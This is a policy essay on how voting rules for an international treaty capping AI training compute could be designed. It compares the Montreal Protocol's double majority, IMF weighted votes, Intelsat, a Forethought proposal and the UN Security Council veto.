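The record shows that governments can cut a limit, learn more and soon cut it again. In Copenhagen, the parties agreed to end CFCs four years earlier than the date they had set in London 29 months before. A decision to lower a compute cap could be as short as the line in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* that replaces 3.1 with 2.8 in a formula for HCFC limits. But compute caps would have to be revised much more often. The parties returned to the subject every two to three years in the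 1990s, then after eight years, then after eleven.

None of the seven adjustments appears to have gone to a vote. UNEP's report of the London meeting records that the parties adopted the adjustments by consensus, and there is no known case since of the two-thirds rule being used to pass one. So nobody has seen how a powerful state behaves when a double majority outvotes it.

The rule may still have influenced the talks. A government that knows the others could eventually vote has a reason to settle while it can still shape the text, as Russia did over nerve agents in 2019. But consensus could also have come easily because most governments wanted the cuts, and the Montreal record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

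### New chemicals need ratification

Adjustments can change the limits only for chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to phase out CFCs and halons faster, but they needed the London Amendment to limit carbon tetrachloride and other solvents, create the fund and change the voting rule.

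The adjustments were binding by March 1991. The amendment was due to enter into force at the start of 1992 but was delayed by late ratifications, according to a speech summarised in UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. It took effect that August, about seventeen months after the adjustments.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows the difference more clearly. It controls hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Several governments proposed controlling them in 2009, but the parties did not agree until 2016, by consensus, after nearly 24 hours of continuous talks and "moments of near collapse", according to IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*. The amendment took effect over 26 months later, on 1 January 2019, and only for parties that had ratified it. China accepted it in 2021, and the United States ratified it in October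 2022, six years after the agreement. At a g of 6, a compute cap would loosen more than 46,000-fold in six years.

The parties could have adopted the Kigali Amendment by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. They had little reason to, because the amendment would not bind an outvoted state that declined to ratify it.

This affects how drafters should define a compute cap. If a treaty capped only pretraining and developers moved their effort into reinforcement learning, members could lower the pretraining cap by adjustment but would need an amendment to cover reinforcement learning, and the United States or China could stay outside that amendment. If the cap covered all the compute used to develop a model, members could make later changes by adjustment, which is faster. This broader definition would also give the other members more power over the leading AI states, which would have to agree to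 it at the start.

### Counting today's votes

The Protocol now has 198 parties: 197 states and the European Union. The EU can cast its member states' votes for them but gets no extra vote, so there are at most 197 votes. Developing countries hold about 148 of these, and other countries hold about 49.

If everyone votes, a two-thirds majority is 132 votes. Even if all 49 industrial states vote yes, a proposal still needs 83 developing countries, and a majority of that group is only 75. Any proposal that reaches two thirds therefore also has a majority of developing countries, which makes the separate requirement for one redundant.

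The test for industrial countries does matter, because the 148 developing countries can reach the required 132 votes on their own and could otherwise tighten everyone's limits. The test lets 25 industrial states block a decision, whereas blocking under a plain two-thirds rule would take 66 states.

The developing countries' test can matter when few of them turn up. Let A be the number of developing countries voting and B the number of industrial ones. If every industrial state votes yes, a two-thirds majority needs about (2A − B)/3 developing countries, while a majority of their group needs a little over A/2. The second number is larger when

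A < 2B

With 49 industrial states voting, the requirement for a separate majority of developing countries can change the result only if fewer than 98 developing countries vote. In London in 1990, with about 24 developing and 29 industrial votes, it would have mattered a great deal. Membership then grew, mostly among developing countries, and the double majority they had won to protect themselves came to protect mainly the industrial states.

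A compute treaty could go through the same change. Suppose it started with four leading AI states and six others. A two-thirds majority would take seven votes, which the leading states could reach with three of the others. Also requiring a majority of the others, which is four, would give them some protection. After 50 more non-leading countries joined, that requirement would make no difference, but requiring a majority of the leading states would matter more than before.

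### Which states belong in the group

For a compute cap, the obvious voting groups are the leading AI states and everyone else. The Protocol's industrial group has about 49 votes, so the United States needs 24 other members to join it to block an adjustment. A group of leading AI states would be very small, and its size would determine how much power each member had.

If the United States and China are the only members, a majority is two, so the double majority gives each a veto over any decision. With three members, two can outvote the third. With four, a majority is three, so one state can be outvoted but any two can block a decision.

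The participation condition from the earlier example roughly shows what this is worth to one of them. In that example, membership was worth 10 before any votes, losing a vote subtracted 40, and a pair of vetoes left a value of 6 because of deadlock. Suppose a member opposes a cut, each of the others in its group is equally likely to vote either way, and the rest of the treaty's members always provide the two-thirds majority.

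| Leading states in the group | Votes needed | Opponents needed to block | Chance of losing | Value of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12.5% | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 31% | −2.5 |

A group of four does almost as well as two vetoes, but a group of three or five does badly. The figure for four is probably a little high, because two opponents can still cause deadlock, which reduces everyone's gains. Even so, it suggests that a state might accept a rule under which it could lose a vote, if it needed only one partner to block a decision.

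The assumption that the other members vote independently is weak. The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a third and fourth member would have to come from states with far less. Most of the likely candidates, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, are American allies. If two of them joined and usually voted with Washington, China would lose whenever the United States supported a cut that China opposed. If China had a 50 per cent chance of losing, its membership would be worth minus 10. The United States, with two reliable partners, would almost never lose.

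China could ask for a partner of its own, such as Russia. But if each pair always voted together, the group would split two against two on any disputed cut, and both powers would have a veto again. Expanding the group from two members to four changes the result only if at least one member sometimes votes against its usual partner. India might be such a member, though it has less compute than the leading two.

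Drafters would then have to justify its place by some measure other than compute. They could set a number, as the Protocol did with its threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person, such as a minimum share of the world's advanced AI chips. By the supercomputer figures, only the United States and China would qualify at 10 per cent. At 1 or 2 per cent several more states might, but the list would change as governments built data centres. Drafters would also have to decide whose chips count. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, either the host state or the United States could claim its chips. Assigning chips to the company's home state would make the group smaller.

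A similar division of states may also be the wrong one for compute. In the ozone talks, the main dispute was between rich countries that had used the chemicals for decades and poor ones that wanted to industrialise. Most members within each group wanted roughly the same things, so a majority in each was a fair sign that both sides agreed. The dispute over compute is partly between states with frontier developers and states without them, but the most important rivalry is among the states that have them. A majority of "leading AI states" could therefore approve a change that China had voted against.

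An alternative is to put the United States and its allies in one group and China and its partners in the other. Neither group could then outvote the other. But the United States could lose a vote within its own group if European governments wanted a lower cap than it did, and many countries would refuse to pick a side. The Seabed Authority's chambers, which group states by economic interest, don't require countries to pick a side, but they don't guarantee any one state the power to block a decision.

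### What made agreement easier on ozone

The Protocol had several advantages that a compute treaty would lack or have only in part. The first cuts were possible because chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs. The substitutes were more expensive at first, and developing countries complained in 1989 that nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. But a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and it does less harm to the ozone layer. The closest thing to a substitute for training compute is a better algorithm, which gives developers the same dangerous capability with fewer operations, so it makes a cap easier to live with but also less useful.

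Staying outside also meant losing trade. The London text banned parties from importing the original CFCs and halons from non-members from 1990, and from exporting them to non-members from 1993. It treated a state as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted, so a government that joined but rejected some of the limits would still lose that trade. Members of a compute treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. This would put real pressure on most countries, but less on China, which makes some of its own, and hardly any on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

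The fund helped poor countries with the cost of giving up cheap chemicals. Payments or shared access to AI could similarly bring states without frontier developers into a compute treaty and keep them there, but their participation matters less for compute than it did for ozone. No fund could compensate the United States for what its government thinks it would lose by falling behind China.

CFCs had few important producers, as AI compute does. In 1987 the two parties that mattered most were the United States and the European Community, according to an American negotiator's oral history published by ADST. By 1990 the Protocol's 60 parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption. AI compute is even more concentrated, so a deal between two governments would cover most of it. But the United States and the European Community were allies. Although the United States was pressing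 for deeper cuts than the Europeans wanted, neither had to worry that the other would use a hidden stock of CFCs to gain a military advantage.

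## Weighted voting as at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, weights its members' votes roughly by the size of their economies. The United States can block the IMF's most important decisions even if the other 190 members all support them. A compute treaty could copy the IMF's weights or weight votes by how much AI compute each state has. Weighting by compute would give the United States a much larger share of the votes, because it has about a quarter of the world's economic output but roughly three quarters of its AI compute.

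### How the IMF allots votes

Each IMF member has a quota, the sum of money it must be ready to provide. The IMF expresses quotas in special drawing rights (SDR), its own unit of account, and a member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which according to an IMF paper on its reforms together make up 5.502 per cent of the total.

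The members now hold about 5.04 million votes, so there are roughly 277,000 basic votes, or about 1,450 for each of the 191 members. These add very little to the United States' total, since it has some 830,000 votes from its quota alone, but they make up nearly all the votes of the smallest members, as they did for Tuvalu, which had 755 votes in 2010. The United States holds 17.42 per cent of quotas and 16.49 per cent of votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, so basic votes reduce its share by about one percentage point.

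The formula that guides quotas gives 50 per cent of the weight to a country's economic output, 30 per cent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 per cent to the variability of its foreign earnings and capital flows, and 5 per cent to its reserves, and then narrows the gaps between members, according to an IMF staff paper. But governments negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ greatly from countries' shares of the world economy. China produces about 17 per cent of world output but has about 6 per cent of the votes.

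A board of 25 directors takes most decisions. A few large members have a director each, and the other members share directors. Ethiopia and 16 other African countries share a director who casts 1.40 per cent of the votes. The directors usually settle matters without a formal vote, but they know how a vote would go.

### Majorities of 50, 70 and 85 per cent

Most decisions, including loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. Major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of all votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Under the IMF's founding treaty, setting the interest rate that borrowers pay or suspending a member's voting rights requires 70 per cent. Changing quotas, creating new SDRs or selling gold requires 85 per cent. Amending the treaty requires 85 per cent of the votes and the agreement of three fifths of the members.

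A member can block a decision alone if its share of the votes is larger than the gap between the required majority and 100 per cent. For decisions that need 85 per cent, it must have more than 15 per cent. The United States has 16.49 per cent, so it can block any of these decisions. No other member has enough votes to do so alone. In the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), Japan had 6.16 per cent and China 6.09 per cent, and quotas have hardly changed since. Even Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 per cent, which is too little to block a decision.

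China has a similar veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded and which opened in 2016. Major decisions there need 75 per cent of the votes, and China has about 26 per cent. The United States and China have therefore each secured a veto through weighted voting where they were strong enough to write the rules.

Weighted voting can produce quick decisions. South Korea announced on 21 November 1997 that it would ask the IMF for an emergency loan, and the board approved about $21 billion on 4 December, thirteen days later. At a g of 6, a compute cap would loosen by about 7 per cent in that time. But South Korea wanted the loan, whereas a lower compute cap would restrict the members it affected. Neither the United States nor China has borrowed from the IMF for decades, so no IMF vote has forced either of them to give up anything comparable to a training run.

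The Trump administration, which has left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, says it remains committed to the IMF. The US veto may help explain that, though the IMF also requires very little of the United States. However, a veto does not let its holder make the IMF act. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the IMF to say more about how exchange rates and non-market policies cause global imbalances, or "risk being sidelined", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

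### Five years to change the weights

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and move some voting power to emerging economies. According to the IMF, Brazil, China, India and Russia would be among its ten largest members. China's share of the votes would rise from about 4 to about 6 per cent. The American share would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the United States would keep its veto.

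The package included an amendment that needed acceptance by 113 members holding 85 per cent of the votes. The United States then had 16.75 per cent, enough to block it. President Obama's government supported the reform but needed Congress's approval to accept it, and Congress had still not acted in March 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The Express Tribune reported that the delay was one reason Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa launched their own monetary fund and development bank that July.

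Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016, just over five years after the governors had agreed on it. By then 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. Without the American votes the total would have been about 77 per cent.

Congress had a particular reason to delay, since raising the American quota meant committing American money, whereas votes based on compute would not cost anything. But the delay also shows that a legislature the government does not control can end up holding a country's veto. If each change to a compute treaty needed a new act of Congress, the president's support would not be enough.

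The latest review has not changed the weights. On 15 December 2023 the governors adopted a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, according to an IMF paper. Because all quotas would grow by the same proportion, voting shares would not change and the United States would keep its veto, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. But the increase stalled in the United States. A spending bill that passed in March 2026 left it out, according to the Reuters journalist David Lawder. The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent, most recently to November 2026.

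### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure, now called the Banzhaf index. A member's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's yes or no would change the result.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. For each member, the other two can vote in four ways.

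| Member | Votes | When its vote decides | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Whenever B, C or both vote yes | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| B | 49 | When A votes yes and C votes no | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| C | 1 | When A votes yes and B votes no | 1 of 4, or 25% |

B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because either can give A the one more vote it needs. If A had 51 votes and B had 48, A would decide every vote and the other two would have a power index of zero.

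Banzhaf found a case in Nassau County, New York, where six supervisors had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to pass a measure. Any two of the three with the most votes could pass a measure together. The supervisor with 21 votes could never change the result, although he had 18 per cent of the votes.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it measures the power that the voting rule gives each member and ignores which members are allies. This is useful when nobody knows how members will vote, but less useful for a treaty dominated by two rivals.

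### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed recent proposal for weighted votes in AI is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research organisation Forethought published as work in progress in January 2026. It proposes that governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which Western governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

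The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their role in making chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. Each member's votes would depend on its share of ownership in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
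|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | For countries |
| Other investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | For countries, but not for companies |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

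With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone, because they need only a simple majority. On the Banzhaf index, it would have all the power in these decisions and the other members would have none. Forethought accepts this, arguing that the most likely alternative is that the United States builds AGI without partners, and that it would not accept less control.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what values developers give it, when to deploy a model, whether to release one publicly, and how to enforce or amend the treaty. The United States could block any of them. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the votes, almost exactly the other founders' combined share. Those votes could also come from outside investors, but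 the United States would still need the agreement of five other founders, because two thirds of nine is six.

The founders' test is the allies' main protection, and the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves it out. The weighted test alone might not protect them, because Forethought does not specify whether company-owned equity counts towards the total when two thirds is calculated. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and it did not count, the United States would have 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision by itself.

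Forethought's proposal also includes a compute threshold. Members would need the project's permission to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. This is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would apparently be enough, and the United States could raise or lower the threshold by itself. The initial threshold is a thousand times that of MIRI's proposed ban, and most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than a tenth of that compute.

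Members of Forethought's project put in money and get back profits, chips and access to the strongest models, so an ally might accept a permanent American majority in return for its share. A compute cap produces no profits to divide. The main thing it offers China is American restraint, which China would not get from a treaty that let the United States raise the limit at will. In the earlier participation example, G would fall to about zero, and membership would be worth −20 to China even if it had not yet lost a vote.

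The founders' test transfers to a compute body because it adds a count of named states to the weighted vote, much like the Montreal Protocol's double majority. The list of major decisions also transfers, as long as drafters include changes to the compute cap.

### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

Votes in the original Intelsat depended on use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also included very long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. A limit on the votes of later members guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5 per cent.

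Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed the support of at least one European government. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan supported the United States. A compute treaty could use this rule to limit delay while still requiring the higher majority at first. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

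The 1964 agreement was temporary and required the United States to call talks on a permanent one. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much Americans used the satellites. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell further, to about a quarter in the 1980s.

The Americans had expected to lose influence over time. They accepted this in exchange for early control because they wanted a working system before the Soviet Union had one. The IMF's members had no such deal with Washington in 2010. A compute treaty could likewise set a date on which its first weights expire, so that a member that benefits from them can't keep them by doing nothing. But Forethought warns that the United States may refuse such a trade if it expects its lead to grow, and its share of the world's AI compute has been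 growing.

Intelsat's founders were also all American allies. The Americans kept the talks out of the UN partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall them. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a rival system, which stayed small and did little harm to Intelsat, but a rival outside a compute cap could defeat the cap's purpose.

### Votes in proportion to compute

The newest estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on 27 October 2026. It estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute was even higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 per cent, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which reports on the same research.

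With 72 per cent of the votes, the United States could pass a decision alone under a simple or two-thirds majority rule. It would need 3 more percentage points under a three-quarters rule and 13 more under an 85 per cent rule. It could block any decision under all four rules, while China, with 10 per cent, could not block one alone under any of them.

When a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, China can block it alone only if it holds more than 15 per cent, and whether it does depends on how the treaty measures compute.

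| Measure | United States | China | Could China block alone at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of large AI chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Not at exactly 15% |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | No |
| Number of AI chips | – | About 18% | Yes |
| Electrical power of AI chips | – | About 11% | No |

The figures in the first row come from Epoch AI, those by chip count from 何, and those by power from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China's share is larger by number of chips than by compute because China relies more on weaker chips. A Chinese negotiator would prefer to count chips, but a compute cap limits operations.

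The Chinese figures are also uncertain. Notes by the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If China's share is 10 per cent at that middle estimate, the full range would put it at roughly 8 to 14 per cent. To claim votes for those chips, Beijing would have to declare hardware that reached it in breach of American export controls.

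Drafters would also have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many systems remotely. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Some of it is abroad, so counting by owner would probably raise the American share.

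If proposals need 85 per cent of the votes to pass, China's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, is higher than its share of the votes. Suppose the United States has 72 per cent of the votes, China has 10, and nine other states have 2 each. A proposal that the United States supports then needs either China and two of the smaller states or, without China, seven of the smaller states. A state's index is the share of combinations of the other states' votes in which its own vote decides the outcome. It is 54 per cent for the United States, 45 per cent for China and 3.5 per cent for each of the smaller states.

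That figure for China is too optimistic, because it assumes the nine states vote at random. Suppose the United States wants a cut that China opposes, and the cut passes if at least seven of the nine side with Washington. If each does so with a probability of 60 per cent, the cut passes 23 per cent of the time. If the probability is 90 per cent, as it might be for close American allies, it passes 95 per cent of the time. A cut that China wants and the United States opposes never passes.

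### Building chips to win votes

When votes are allocated by compute, a government that buys more AI chips also gains influence over the cap. The United States and China already have strong reasons to buy as many chips as they can, so the extra votes would usually add little incentive, but they would add a lot near a veto threshold. If decisions required 85 per cent of the votes, going from 14.5 to 15.5 per cent would give China a veto, while going from 11 to 12 per cent would do almost nothing for it.

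China could reach a 15 per cent share quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in any one year make up about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold. A country with 10 per cent of the existing stock would pass 15 per cent within a year if it got a little over 18 per cent of that year's chips.

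China could hardly get enough votes for a veto with its own chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States could therefore use its export controls to decide each year whether China had a veto, which China would be unlikely to accept. The rule would also give the United States a new reason to tighten its controls and China a new reason to smuggle chips.

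Allocating votes by compute could help inspectors find chips. A cap works only if inspectors know where the chips are, and governments have reasons to hide them. If a state got votes only for chips that inspectors had verified, it would have a reason to declare them. Some governments would probably declare old or broken chips to gain votes, so inspectors would have to test performance.

Drafters could remove the incentive to build compute for votes by fixing the weights on the day the treaty opened for signature, but the weights would quickly become outdated. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the members took five years to agree on new weights, as the IMF's did, the old ones would reflect about one hundredth of the compute in existence. China would not want its share frozen at 10 per cent if it expected to catch up, and the United States, with 72 per cent, would have no reason to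 agree to new weights later.

### Caps on weights and other bases

If a ceiling like Intelsat's limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes, the United States would have 40 per cent and the others would share 60 per cent in proportion to their compute. China's share would rise from 10 to about 21 per cent, enough to block a cut alone under an 85 per cent majority rule. Other states would hold the remaining 39 per cent, and any group of them with more than 15 per cent of the total vote could also block a cut. Such a body might take almost as long to agree as one that worked by consensus.

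Some bases have nothing to do with compute. The table compares them at a required majority of 85 per cent.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | Members that could block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | 10% | United States |
| The same, capped at 40% | 40% | 21% | United States and China |
| IMF votes | 16.5% | 6.1% | United States |
| Population | 4% | 17% | China and India |
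| Contributions to the UN budget, 2025–2027 | 22% | 20% | United States and China |

Allocating votes by population would fit the claim that everyone bears the risk, but the United States would be no more likely to accept that than one vote per state.

Weights could also follow a state's role in supplying chips. That would favour the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which could help enforce a cap by refusing to sell to violators. It would also favour Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 何. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not accept it as a voting state. Excluding Taiwan would leave out the most important supplier.

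Weighting votes by financial contributions comes closest to what both leading AI states would need. On the UN's current scale, each of them could block a decision alone if decisions required 85 per cent of the vote. No other state could, since Japan, the third-largest contributor, has a share of about 7 per cent. The scale already exists, so negotiators wouldn't have to agree on a way to count chips. However, the United States has fallen far behind on its UN payments, and it could lose its ability to block under a treaty that gave votes only for money actually paid.

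Shares of the UN budget also change with the economy. The UN recalculates them every three years, and China's has risen from about 8 per cent in 2016 to 20 per cent. If a compute treaty had started in 2016 with these weights and an 85 per cent majority rule, China could not have blocked a decision alone until 2022. A government that wanted a guaranteed veto would ask the drafters to grant it one by name in the treaty.

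## A veto for each leading AI state

The surest way to give a state a veto is to name it in the treaty. At the IMF, the United States can block major decisions only while it holds more than 15 per cent of the votes. Britain and France can still veto UN Security Council resolutions because the UN Charter names them as permanent members, even though several countries without a veto now have larger economies. Removing their vetoes would require amending the Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

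### How the Security Council votes

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as whether to put a topic on the agenda, which need only nine votes.

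Two proposals about the UN mission in Western Sahara failed on 30 October 2026. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the mission at the end of April 2027. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed without a veto because it got only three of the nine votes it needed, with one against and eleven abstentions. The mission's mandate ran out the next day, six months before the American draft would have closed the mission.

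The table shows how much harder it is to pass a proposal with each additional veto. It assumes a fifteen-member body that needs nine yes votes, where each member is equally likely to vote yes or no and nobody abstains. The last two columns give the Banzhaf index.

| States with a veto | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that it passes over China's objection | Power index of China | Power index of a member without a veto |
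|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| United States and China | 12.5% | 0 | 25% | 5.6% |
| The five permanent members | 2.6% | 0 | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Governments do not vote at random, so the percentages matter less than the differences between the rows. China's own veto fully protects it from unwelcome decisions, whoever else has one. China has the most power to get decisions passed when only it and the United States have vetoes. Even members without a veto then have about eleven times more influence than they would if five states had one. A compute treaty that copied the Security Council's list would let Russia, Britain and France each block a cut to the limits, though together they hold only a small share of the world's AI compute.

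### Why the great powers insisted in 1945

Nearly every important decision in the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, needed unanimity, so any member of the Council could block it. Even so, the United States never joined the League. Japan, Germany and Italy left in the 1930s, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. The UN's planners wanted a Security Council that could order sanctions and military action and bind every member, so they kept the veto only for the states whose forces would do most of the fighting.

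Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Stalin expected to be in a minority in the new organisation and remembered the Soviet Union's expulsion from the League of Nations. The Americans remembered that the Senate had refused to approve membership of the League. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state until 1944, later wrote that his government would not have stayed in the UN for a day without a veto. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Australia proposed to remove the veto from decisions on settling disputes peacefully. The proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, after the great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without the formula. The Senate then approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

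The veto worked if its aim was to get the great powers to join and stay. None of the five has ever left. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council for seven months in 1950, and while it was away the other members authorised military help for South Korea. It came back in August and has not boycotted the Council since.

The Council has been much less successful at acting. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 58 draft resolutions and three amendments that vetoes blocked between 2000 and September 2025. Thirty-seven of those drafts concerned Syria or the wider Middle East, including the Palestinian question. The Council adopted about 1,500 resolutions in that period, so vetoes stopped fewer than one draft in twenty-five. Vetoes are concentrated on subjects where a permanent member is protecting itself or an ally, and a compute cap would always be such a subject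 for the United States and China.

Vetoes have become more common since relations between the great powers worsened. Vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent group that follows the Council's work. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026).

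On 17 September Russia and China also vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024. A compute treaty's technical body would do the same kind of work, and if its mandate had to be renewed, a state with a veto could close it because it disliked the findings.

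Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. It discussed the Iran vote two weeks later, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The debates oblige governments to defend their vetoes in public, but the Assembly can't overturn a veto. The debates had already begun when the seven drafts failed in 2024.

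### Proposals that nobody tables

Veto counts leave out proposals that sponsors drop because they expect a veto, so a fall in vetoes can mean that members agree more or that they have stopped proposing contested resolutions. The Security Council never passed a resolution to end the Vietnam War, yet no permanent member vetoed one. The United States submitted a draft calling for peace talks in 1966, but the Council never voted on it. In its *April 2026 Monthly Forecast*, Security Council Report writes that divisions among the five permanent members have hindered meaningful engagement on Myanmar, Sudan and Ukraine, among other conflicts. In 2025 the number of vetoes fell to its lowest since 2021, but the Council also met less often and adopted fewer decisions, according to the UN.

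A small model shows how this could happen with a compute cap. Suppose the United States and China each have a veto and g is 6. One of them, the strict state, wants the cap to stay as strict as it was at the start. The other, the relaxed state, wants a cap that permits training worth four times as much, and it would dislike a cap that permits half that much as much as one that permits twice that much.

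| Months since the cap was set | Training it permits, compared with the start | Strictest new level the relaxed state would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 times | None |
| 9 | 3.8 times | None |
| 12 | 6 times | 2.7 times |
| 18 | 14.7 times | 1.1 times |

For the first nine months, the relaxed state gains by doing nothing, since the cap is drifting towards the level it wants. It would veto any cut, so a sensible technical body would not propose one, and no disagreement would appear in the minutes. After a year, the cap has drifted past that level, and the relaxed state would accept a partial cut. It would agree to restore almost the original strictness only after eighteen months, by which time developers could have trained models equivalent to nearly fifteen times the original limit.

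Under a majority rule, the strict state could call a vote in the first month to cut the compute limit. The relaxed state might lose that vote, so it would want a veto.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed an arms control body in which no great power could veto its own punishment. In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, consisting of the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. By March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had written a plan. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could not build such plants themselves, so finding one would be a clear warning, and other governments would have perhaps a year to respond.

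President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch thought the plan lacked a penalty, and on 14 June 1946 he proposed swift and certain punishment for states that broke the rules. He told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

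Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with his own plan. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. In July he rejected the American plan and defended the veto. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, based on Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

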